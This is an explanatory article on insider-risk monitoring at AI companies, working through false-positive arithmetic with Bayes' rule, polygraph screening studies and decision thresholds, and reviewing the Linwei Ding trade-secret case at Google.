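# Insider-risk indicators at AI companies and the problem of false positives

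## What insider-risk indicators are and how a flag becomes an investigation

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. The definition in *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a training course from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers employees, contractors, temporary staff, trusted business partners and people who have left. Insider-risk indicators are the facts and figures that an organisation uses to judge which insiders might do harm and how well protected it is if someone tries.

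Passwords and firewalls stop people who lack permission, but the Software Engineering Institute warns that insiders can get past physical and electronic defences by legitimate means. Because insiders have permission, every step in a theft can be one that the company allows.

### What there is to take

The most valuable thing an AI company holds is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed some thirty experts on protecting weights, explains that a thief would want them above anything else because they are the product of huge computing power, large datasets and many technical improvements. The reported computing costs of training were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge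 of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Running a model cost under half a cent per thousand word-pieces in 2024.

Besides weights, AI companies have to protect source code, training data, designs for chips and data centres (US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking files on both), unpublished research methods, and plans for what to build next. Much of this is harder to monitor than weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them leaves a large trace. RAND notes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, which no log would record, and many more people need to know it. Indicators that depend on the movement of data will therefore protect weights better than ideas.

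Insider risk includes sabotage as well as theft. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises US organisations on security, revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026. The agency now warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

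Even a large transfer of model weights isn't necessarily suspicious, because engineers move weights as part of their job. They copy checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model in training) between computing clusters and load them to find bugs. RAND found that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give the user full access to the weights. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have such access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

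How useful a flag on a large copy is depends on how freely researchers can read model weights. Where access is unrestricted, large copies are routine. RAND describes an alternative in which each approved researcher works inside a secure environment and may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than eighty years to remove a one-terabyte model. A thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, but even a tenth of the size would take eight years, and an attempt to go faster would stand out.

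### Careless, coerced and malicious people

Many leaks happen without anyone meaning harm. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) sorts unintentional incidents into four groups: accidental disclosure, falling for phishing or similar trickery, mishandled paper records, and lost or stolen devices. A malicious insider deliberately misuses access, for example to steal trade secrets.

Coerced insiders fall between the two. An adversary can threaten an employee's family or create leverage where none existed. RAND describes persuading someone to copy one supposedly harmless file and then threatening to expose them for it. Recruiters also lie about who they are. A stranger may approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, claiming to share the concern and have a plan. Such employees have become easier to find because foreign actors now collect data on US workforces on an unprecedented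 scale, according to *Insider Threat Mitigation for US Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a paper from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies.

A coerced engineer who knowingly copies weights counts as a malicious insider because the misuse is deliberate, while someone who leaves a laptop on a train does not. The distinction matters because RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people without malice. A monitoring system can detect a real security lapse but also cast suspicion of theft on someone who was only careless.

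### Three kinds of indicator

An indicator is either an observable fact that security staff treat as a sign that malicious activity is more likely, or a measure of how well the organisation guards against such activity. A flag is a report from software or a colleague that a particular person's conduct matches an indicator.

Behavioural analytics software models each person's or group's usual activity and scores departures from it. Vendors sell it as "user and entity behaviour analytics" (UEBA). Suppose an engineer normally reads 5 gigabytes a day from the research store, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) of 2 gigabytes. If the engineer reads 25 gigabytes one day, that is (25 − 5) ÷ 2 = 10 standard deviations above their norm. The software combines this with other departures, such as a new device or an odd hour, into a single score, say 94 out of 100, and raises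 a flag if the score passes a cut-off. Some scores draw on more than computer use. The US government's National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF, 2018) includes scoring on "behavioral and workplace factors" in its model of a mature programme. The score measures how unusual the activity is, not the person's intent, so a new project or a new baby can raise it as readily as a theft.

With a rule-based flag, someone writes a condition, such as "more than 100 gigabytes downloaded from the weight store in a day", and the software reports every case that meets it. This requires no model of anybody's habits. The Software Engineering Institute prints an example from its laboratory under the title "Possible Theft of IP". To check the final weeks of people who have left, the query finds accounts that administrators have disabled and lists every e-mail over 50,000 bytes that those accounts sent to outside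 addresses in the last 30 days. Most photographs are larger than 50,000 bytes, so the query would also list a leaver who had e-mailed a holiday picture to a friend.

Colleagues raise flags too. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed concerning behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Because the figure covers only convicted employees, it does not show how often people notice the same things about colleagues who steal nothing.

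Screening coverage is the share of people in sensitive roles whose required background checks are complete and up to date. In its benchmark for a company that wants to withstand insiders and criminal gangs, RAND calls for background checks on all employees, and for extensive screening every six months of anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. If 200 people have such access and 184 of them were screened in the past six months, coverage is 92 percent. Some organisations replace reviews every few years with continuous vetting, which automatically checks records on people they have already screened.

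Coverage describes the company as a whole, whereas behavioural scores and rules pick out individuals. A figure of 92 percent is not evidence against the 16 people whose checks have lapsed, so coverage cannot itself produce a false positive, meaning a flag on an innocent person. But the background checks behind it can still harm innocent people, because a check may turn up a debt, an old arrest, relatives abroad, or a record that belongs to somebody else with the same name. If the company screens the same 200 people twice a year and one check in twenty turns up something that needs a follow-up, it will have 20 adverse findings a year with coverage at 100 percent, quite possibly all on people who will never steal anything.

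An analyst who investigates anomalous activity eventually has to ask about a person, because all such activity belongs to an account and nearly every account belongs to someone. *Insider Threat*, a page from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center archived in 2020, says that programmes "target anomalous activities, not individuals". That is fair as a statement of intent, and the centre couples it with protections for privacy and whistleblowers.

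### From log record to referral

Suppose that at 23:40 on a Tuesday, an engineer copies 300 gigabytes of checkpoints from the research store to a cluster they have never used. The storage system logs the account, time, files, number of bytes and destination. It writes millions of such records a day, and nobody suspects the engineer yet.

Within minutes the copy triggers the 100-gigabyte rule. The analytics software also gives the engineer's day a score of 94, above the company's cut-off of 90, and the two alerts merge into one flag under the engineer's name. Because both alerts respond to the same 300 gigabytes, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

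The next morning, an analyst does triage, sorting flags into those to close and those to pursue. This takes perhaps ten minutes. The analyst checks whether the activity was a scheduled job, whether it has a work ticket, and whether anyone else on the team did the same. There is no ticket, and the staff directory shows that the engineer resigned last week. Theis lists an announced resignation among the signs of intellectual-property theft, but people who change jobs for ordinary reasons also announce their resignations. The analyst passes the case on.

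Any human review of a flag is an inquiry, from that ten-minute check to a formal investigation, but it becomes more serious at this stage. CISA recommends that a group from security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams assess concerning activity, Security Today reports. In January 2026 the agency published separate advice on assembling such a team, which the law firm Covington considers relevant well beyond critical infrastructure, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. In the invented case, the group reads a month of the engineer's logs and then speaks to the engineer's manager, who now knows about the suspicion and will write the engineer's reference.

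At this stage, federal agencies must follow US minimum standards, which, as summarized by ODNI (2021), require staff to be trained in privacy and civil-liberties law, in handling records and in how to respond. NITTF adds case-management software to protect the integrity of the inquiry. Private companies can adopt as much or as little of these standards as they like, within employment and privacy law.

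The manager may explain that the old cluster shuts down on Friday, that the engineer was moving the team's work before leaving, and that a colleague had filed the ticket under another project. The group then closes the case, records why, and decides how long to keep the file. If the destination instead turns out to be a server that the engineer rents privately, and the engineer has no explanation, the company cuts off access, preserves the evidence and refers the case to outside authorities such as the FBI. The law requires federal agencies to refer certain suspicions, and RAND recommends that AI companies report severe breaches, confirmed or suspected, to law enforcement.

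Until someone checked the destination, the two cases looked the same.

### Four possible outcomes

Monitoring has four possible outcomes for each person, because the person either is or is not a malicious insider and the system either flags them or does not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious insider** | True positive: the system catches a real insider | False negative: the system misses a real insider |
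| **Innocent person** | False positive: an innocent person comes under suspicion | True negative: an innocent person is left alone |

The engineer with the closing cluster belongs in the lower left-hand box. People often confuse the rates that come out of this table, because each is a share of a different group:

- The base rate is the share of a population who are malicious insiders in a stated period, whether or not anyone flags them.
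- Sensitivity is the share of malicious insiders whom an indicator flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom an indicator flags in a stated period.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are malicious insiders.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an indicator appears among malicious insiders than among innocent people, in other words sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate.

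Sensitivity is the share of guilty employees that a rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged employees who are guilty. A rule could flag every thief in the company and still have very low precision because thieves are so rare.

A false-positive rate means very little without the period it covers and the step at which the company counts errors. Either can make the rate look better than it is. A rule that flags 1 percent of innocent staff each week will usually flag far more than 1 percent of them over a year. If the company counts only referrals, its error statistics leave out the engineer, who was flagged but never referred.

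The right-hand column poses a harder problem because it includes both missed thieves and honest colleagues. The company can't tell them apart, so it can't calculate sensitivity from its own records. The Software Engineering Institute asks managers on its course whether they can confidently say that they have not been the victim of an insider attack, and I doubt many can. Surveys don't supply the base rate either. In one that the institute reports, 34 percent of 510 respondents had experienced an insider incident in 2016, but that is a share of organisations, not of people.

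### Key risk indicators

Senior leaders see a handful of numbers every month or quarter rather than individual flags. Some of these numbers are key risk indicators, which are meant to warn them that a risk is rising and usually have a threshold for action. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes them from key performance indicators, which show that a programme is succeeding. Screening coverage can serve as either. A rise to 98 percent shows that the screening team has worked through its backlog, while a fall below a threshold of, say, 95 percent warns that too many people are handling weights without a current check.

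When a leading indicator, which changes before harm occurs, passes its threshold, NIST lets managers mention it in the next periodic report. A lagging indicator, such as a count of confirmed thefts, calls for a separate message because the risk has already exceeded what the organisation tolerates.

According to NIST, a change in a key risk indicator may mean, for example, that a risk has become more likely or its consequences more severe, that a new risk has appeared, or that controls are failing. The number of flags can also change because the security team has changed the score cut-off. If lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 doubles monthly flags, the increase does not mean that more insiders are stealing.

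## Why most flagged people are innocent

If a company employs almost no thieves, nearly everyone its software flags will be innocent, even if the software is good. Changing the score cut-off changes how many people the software flags, but not how many thieves there are. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can be used to calculate the share of flagged people who are innocent.

### Bayes' rule in a company of 4,000

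Applied to flags, the rule is:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all staff who are both guilty and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, guilty or not.

A hypothetical company has 4,000 staff, two of whom are malicious insiders this year, so the base rate is 0.05 percent. Over the year, its monitoring flags 90 percent of malicious insiders (its sensitivity) and 2 percent of innocent staff. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two insiders and about 80 of the 3,998 others.

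| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious insiders** | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| **Innocent people** | 80 | 3,918 | 3,998 |

Precision is 1.8 ÷ 81.8, or 2.2 percent, so the odds are about 44 to 1 that a flagged engineer is innocent. A manager who hears that the software catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest people may well assume that the engineer is probably a thief. Psychologists and statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare thieves are.

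The flag is still very informative, because it raises the chance that this engineer is a malicious insider from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 45. For rare events, precision is roughly the base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio, an approximation that follows from a formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). The likelihood ratio here is 90 ÷ 2 = 45, so the approximation gives 0.05 percent × 45 = 2.25 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

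Even if the software flagged both insiders every time, precision would rise only to 2.4 percent. Reducing false positives would improve it far more. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the software could flag only 1.8 innocent people a year, a false-positive rate of 1.8 ÷ 3,998, or 0.045 percent. That is 44 times lower than the assumed 2 percent, which is already optimistic. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test on synthetic company records, two language models with the same overall score had baseline false-positive rates of 2.1 and 81.3 percent.

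A vendor can truthfully advertise a much higher precision for the same product. If its test data contain one thief for every nine innocent people, 90 percent sensitivity and a 2 percent false positive rate give a precision of 83 percent. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision but warns that it misleads when the test data contain too many of the rare cases. A buyer needs to recalculate precision with a base rate close to their own company's.

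### Adding a second check

Suppose an analyst reviews all 82 flagged people, using a check that catches 80 percent of real insiders and wrongly incriminates 5 percent of innocent people. If the analyst's errors are unrelated to the software's, the review leaves 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 insiders and 80 × 0.05 = 4 innocent people. The share of flagged people who are real insiders rises from 2.2 percent to about 26 percent.

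The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie detectors for screening government employees, describes this arrangement as independent serial testing. The false-positive rates multiply, so tests with rates of 2 percent and 5 percent have a combined rate of 0.1 percent. The sensitivities also multiply, so 90 percent and 80 percent combine to 72 percent. The company accuses far fewer innocent people but misses more thieves.

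Companies often do the opposite and add rules that can each raise a flag alone. If this company applied the analyst's check to all staff and treated a positive result from either source as a flag, it would catch 98 percent of insiders but flag 6.9 percent of innocent people, or 276 a year. Precision would fall to 0.7 percent.

Precision rises to 26 percent only if the analyst's errors are independent of the software's, which is rare in practice. The engineer whose cluster was closing set off two alerts with one job, and the same job would look alarming to an analyst who read the logs. If the analyst wrongly incriminates 40 percent of the innocent people the software flagged, instead of 5 percent, 32 innocent people remain alongside the 1.44 insiders, and precision is only 4.3 percent.

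Reviewers also influence one another. The National Research Council observed that polygraph examiners who saw earlier examiners' results would probably agree more often and be less accurate. An analyst who opens a case that software has scored "94 out of 100" is in a similar position. A review is more independent when it uses facts the software didn't have, such as who controls the destination server.

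EU law requires a person to check every automatic match in air-passenger screening. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the system would produce 500,000 false positives a year in the EU even at 99.9 percent accuracy. They criticise the EU's highest court for presuming that human review can correct these errors without considering how many people the system will inevitably flag by mistake when nearly all passengers are innocent.

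### Small daily rates add up

A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent a day is much worse than one of 2 percent a year. An innocent employee has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through each day without a flag, but only a 78 percent chance of getting through 250 working days (0.999 multiplied by itself 250 times). About 22 percent of innocent staff, or 885 people in the invented company, will receive at least one flag in a year. To keep the yearly figure at 2 percent, the daily rate would have to be about 0.008 percent, or one false flag per 12,400 days worked.

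This calculation treats each day as independent, but the same people tend to do the same unusual work. The software would raise about 1,000 false flags a year either way. If they all fell on the 200 people who handle model weights, each would receive five on average. Fewer people would come under suspicion, but those who did would be flagged repeatedly, and an analyst might start to treat the repetition as evidence.

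One remedy is to wait before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the system useless. If the invented company acted only on a second flag within the year, and flags on different days really were independent, the number of innocent people affected would fall from 885 to about 106. But a thief who copies everything in one night may never produce a second flag.

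### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have known about the problem for about 25 years. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. There are perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records come from an intrusion.

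Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 58 percent of its alarms would be real at that false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, operators would see about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected them to stop responding well before that point, and cited research on power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most people stop trusting a device once half of its alarms are false.

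Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness is how well it suppresses false alarms, and that the anomaly detectors of the time were far from good enough. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that the fallacy "remains in effect".

Axelsson acknowledged that the intrusion frequencies were assumptions. His calculation also treats each small group of log records separately, which makes the task look harder than it has to be. Someone who steals files over several weeks leaves traces in many records, and software that combines them has more evidence than any one record provides. Behavioural analytics combines records in this way to give each person one score for the day. That leaves 4,000 people to judge instead of a million records, but two guilty people in 4,000 is still a very low base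 rate.

### The polygraph study

Polygraph screening is closer to insider-risk screening because it is used on employees, most of whom are loyal. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if a government agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using either a strict cut-off, which most spies would fail, or a lenient one, which most innocent people would pass.

| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
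|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| **Lenient** | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

With the strict cut-off, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the lenient one, it would investigate only 41 people but miss eight of the spies. The lenient test would be right about more than 99.5 percent of employees, but passing everyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

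Passing a polygraph is also weak evidence of innocence. Under the lenient cut-off, a pass reduces the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among federal polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing clears a person of suspicion.

These figures are hypothetical, and the council assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. They don't measure how well any monitoring software works, but the same arithmetic applies to any technique of similar accuracy. The council found that the base rate affects the ratio of false to true positives far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of cut-off does. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of suspects in criminal cases, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty.

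Suppose an AI company learns that a file has leaked and that one of the 20 people who could open it must be responsible. The base rate in that group is 5 percent, so monitoring with 90 percent sensitivity and a 2 percent false positive rate would have a precision of about 70 percent. The same logs are therefore much better evidence when investigating a known theft than when searching the whole workforce for an unknown one.

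The council advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed follow-up, never as a basis for personnel action. In medicine, a more accurate test, such as a biopsy, can follow an imperfect screen, but the council knew of no equivalent for the polygraph. AI companies have a better way to follow up, since they can look up where a suspicious copy of model weights was sent.

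The US Department of Energy reduced its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives. But as the National Research Council had pointed out about a similar FBI proposal, it does not reduce the risk for each innocent person still tested.

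### Nobody knows the base rate at AI companies

The two insiders in the invented company are an assumption, and precision changes a great deal with the number chosen. With sensitivity and false positives as before:

| Base rate per year | Malicious insiders among 4,000 staff | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 200 | 20 | 18% |

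To estimate the base rate of espionage, the National Research Council suggested starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, then adding the spies the government had caught but kept quiet about and an estimate of those it never caught. The total would then be divided by the number of people who had access to critical information. Each of these numbers is harder to determine for AI companies.

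AI companies have very few known insider cases, from only a few years. A company that catches someone may prefer a quiet resignation to a public trial, so no one knows how many cases go unreported. Cases that are never caught are even harder to count. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that research methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and neither has to leave a record on company systems. Nuclear facilities also have little data, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026) lists this scarcity among the main obstacles to detecting insiders there.

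It is also unclear whom to count when calculating the rate of theft. If a company with 4,000 staff has had one thief this year, the rate is 1 in 4,000. But if only 200 people can access the model weights and the thief was one of them, the rate in that group is 1 in 200. Including contractors and recent leavers would enlarge either group. The rate also depends on the offence. The National Research Council thought that improper disclosure of secrets, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. Similarly, many more engineers may keep a few old scripts when they leave than would sell a model.

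A company that has never found a malicious insider can still calculate an upper limit on how common they are. Under the "rule of three", if an event has happened to none of n people, and n is above 30, the highest rate reasonably consistent with that record is 3 ÷ n. At any higher rate, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

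If a company with 4,000 staff goes a year without a case, the limit is 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.075 percent, which is three malicious insiders. A year without a case is therefore compatible with either no insiders or the two assumed earlier. Five such years in a row with the same headcount would lower the limit to 0.015 percent a year.

That limit holds only if the company would have noticed every theft, and a company may not know that an employee has taken a training method to a competitor. If it notices only one theft in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 0.75 percent or 30 insiders.

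Using the upper limit in place of the unknown base rate can harm employees, although it seems prudent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative figures of this kind may backfire in later calculations. If the company puts 0.75 percent into Bayes' rule, the apparent precision of its flags jumps from 2.2 to 25 percent, although it has never caught anyone. Each flagged person would look more than ten times as likely to be guilty because the company doesn't know how much theft goes undetected. It is more honest to calculate precision for a range of base rates, as in the table above.

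### When a small chance of guilt justifies an inquiry

A company should not ignore flags just because their precision is 2 percent. Whether to open an inquiry depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on the probability of guilt. Doctors routinely follow up screening results that will mostly turn out to be false alarms, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test.

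Let p be the probability that a flagged person is guilty, B the benefit of an inquiry if they are, and C the cost if they aren't. The expected gain is p × B, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, and the inquiry is worthwhile when the gain is larger. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

B is the amount by which an inquiry into a real thief reduces the loss, which is less than the full value of what the thief might take. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected and treated one costs 15, and an unneeded intervention costs 5. B is 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, so doctors should intervene when the risk exceeds 5 ÷ 85, or about 6 percent. If inquiries expose only half of the real thieves investigated, B is halved, and the threshold nearly doubles when C is small compared with B.

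More severe responses have a higher C. The table below sets C at 1 for having an analyst quietly check an innocent person's work tickets and logs. The other values of C are invented, and the last two columns show the threshold for a moderate B and a very large B.

| Response | C | Threshold if B is 1,000 | Threshold if B is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet check of tickets and logs | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
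| Interview with the manager and human resources | 50 | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Suspension for a month | 500 | 33% | 0.5% |
| Dismissal | 5,000 | 83% | 4.8% |

In the column where B is 1,000, a flag with a precision of 2.2 percent justifies the quiet check but not an interview. Quiet checks cost 80 units across the 80 innocent people and bring an expected benefit of 1,800 units from the insiders. Interviews would cost 4,000 units for the same benefit. Once an independent check has raised precision to 26 percent, an interview is justified, but suspension and dismissal still aren't.

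*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold for running a further test and another for treating the patient without further testing. Similarly, a flag can justify gathering more evidence long before it justifies drastic action.

An AI company might object that B should be far higher than 1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work, and report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If B is 100,000, the last column seems to imply that the company should suspend all 82 flagged people and dismiss the five or so who remain after the analyst's check, about four of whom are innocent. B would also be almost high enough to justify interviewing all 4,000 employees without waiting for a flag.

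That conclusion comes from comparing each response with doing nothing, but the company has milder options. Suppose that suspension alone secures 99 percent of the benefit, because a suspended employee can no longer reach the weights. Dismissal then adds only 1,000 units of benefit if the person is guilty, but 4,500 units of harm if they are innocent (5,000 minus the 500 that suspension would do anyway). Dismissal is therefore better than suspension only if the probability of guilt is above 4,500 ÷ 5,500, or 82 percent, even with enormous stakes. For the same reason, suspending people before the quiet check is hard to justify unless the theft would be over before the analyst finished.

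The formula gives reliable results only if the values put into it are accurate. The National Research Council advised against relying on such a calculation for polygraph policy because it thought many of the estimates would be weak and saw no scientific way to weigh morale at a national laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It did note that a false positive usually does less harm before hiring than after, when the employer may lose someone with skills that are hard to replace.

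The company receives most of B, while the flagged employee bears much of C. A security team that counts only its own time will set C too low and interview too many people. Asking employees might help, though people may not be good at judging harms to others. When Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about air-travel screening, the answers implied that respondents would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7 percent. The researchers suggested that trust in the authorities might explain this, but wondered whether respondents could properly account for privacy harms to other people.

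The thresholds show how much more evidence a severe response needs. After the analyst's check, the odds of guilt are 1.44 to 4, or 0.36. A severe response requires an 82 percent probability of guilt, or odds of 4.5, so further evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 13. A recent resignation is unlikely to be that strong, but a copy of the weights on a server the engineer rents privately, with no work reason for it, probably is.

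## What the prosecuted AI cases show about warning signs

Court cases show what insiders did, what their employers could have seen, and what eventually exposed them. The most detailed record is from the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. The most recent case is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against him are unproven.

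### Linwei Ding's year of copying

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

Google was already monitoring for theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), it logged file transfers and kept badge times, login addresses and authentication records in one database, which software and analysts searched for malicious activity. It also limited access to the documents at issue to staff whose work involved them, but that group included Ding.

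On 21 May 2022, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account. He uploaded 129 that day, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial. He continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. By then he had transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

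Google didn't notice Ding's copying for more than a year and a half. A member of its security team testified that his method made it harder for the monitoring software to recognise the material as Google's. The volume of traffic also made the copying harder to detect. The Wire China reports that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. If each file counted as one event, Ding's 129 files on the first day were about 21 in every million, close to the 20 in a million that Axelsson assumed for intrusions. Over the whole period, his uploads made up less than one event in a million.

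The only sign still visible was an engineer sending files to his own account. Many honest employees do the same with payslips, photographs or notes for a performance review. If only one employee in a hundred did so in a year, a company of 4,000 would have 40 such employees.

### The outside jobs

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company, offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and attended meetings with potential investors in Rongshu. By 30 May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either role.

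The travel was the part of this that Google could have seen, because its policy required staff to report remote work abroad and its systems limited network access for employees travelling to China. But five months in China is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because an engineer who grew up there might go back for a birth, an illness or a long visit to parents.

The more revealing evidence was in private messages that investigators obtained later. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about an internal Google library and wondered whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. That distinction is real, and many engineers rely on it when they change employers, but Ding still worked at Google and was also copying the documents.

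There was also odd activity on Ding's work laptop. In August 2023, while applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, he uploaded a product video from the laptop to his personal account and made it viewable by anyone with the link. Prosecutors said the technology in the video was Google's. They also said he invented an e-mail address for a Google vice-president to serve as his referee, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day after the supposed vice-president agreed to a phone call. It is unclear whether the call took place.

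Google knew at most about Ding's voice-changing software, not the fake reference that makes it look incriminating. People also use voice changers for games and jokes. A rule against unapproved programs might have led to a reprimand, but it would also have caught many people with no interest in stealing chip designs.

### The inquiry that Google closed

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China, this time to a second personal account, and Google's security team noticed. According to The Wire China, there were 66 files, some with information about Google employees, and the team worried that Ding was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues.

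Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked slightly dishevelled and was putting on his glasses as the call began. Ding said that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that belonged to Google, and Fuller closed the case.

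The flag was correct, but the inquiry ended without catching the thief. Google's logs already contained his uploads from the previous year, which would have contradicted his account. Investigators found them three weeks later, when they searched his network history.

A search of the flagged person's earlier uploads would therefore have been more useful than the interview. It would also have been easier on an innocent employee, who need never have known about it. This is easier to see in hindsight. Most people who say they saved a few files to document their work are probably telling the truth, and reading a year of logs after every such flag would expose a lot of private material to security staff. An analyst could have checked the dates, sizes and destinations of the uploads first, and opened individual files only if those looked suspicious.

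Google also had a chance to discover where Ding was. Prosecutors described a rule called the "Impossible Location Signal", which notifies the security team when an employee's login address and badge scans show different places. On 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at his office in California. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy between the locations of his badge and laptop.

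Even a perfect location rule would have flagged innocent employees. The intern testified that staff swiped badges for one another fairly often after Google told them to return to the office. An employee who extended a holiday abroad and asked a friend to swipe for them would have looked just like Ding, and the friend would have looked like an accomplice. The intern also testified that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up.

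### What exposed him

In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding moved the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By then he had already signed the statement about deleting them. No monitoring of Google's network would have caught this transfer, because both the account and the computer were his.

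On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January without Google's knowledge. He resigned on 26 December, giving 5 January as his last day.

At this point, Google knew that Ding had uploaded company files to a personal account, assured an investigator that he was staying, and then resigned 18 days later. That combination is much rarer than a resignation, although honest people do hide job searches from their employers. It raised no alarm. Two days after resigning, Ding tried to open a number of internal documents, including some that the system blocked, and this raised no alarm either.

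Google acted that night because someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, sent a tip. On 24 November, Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. In his slides, he claimed experience with Google's computing platform and offered to "replicate and upgrade it". MiraclePlus published his biography the next day, so anyone who searched for his name in Chinese could have found it a month before Google did.

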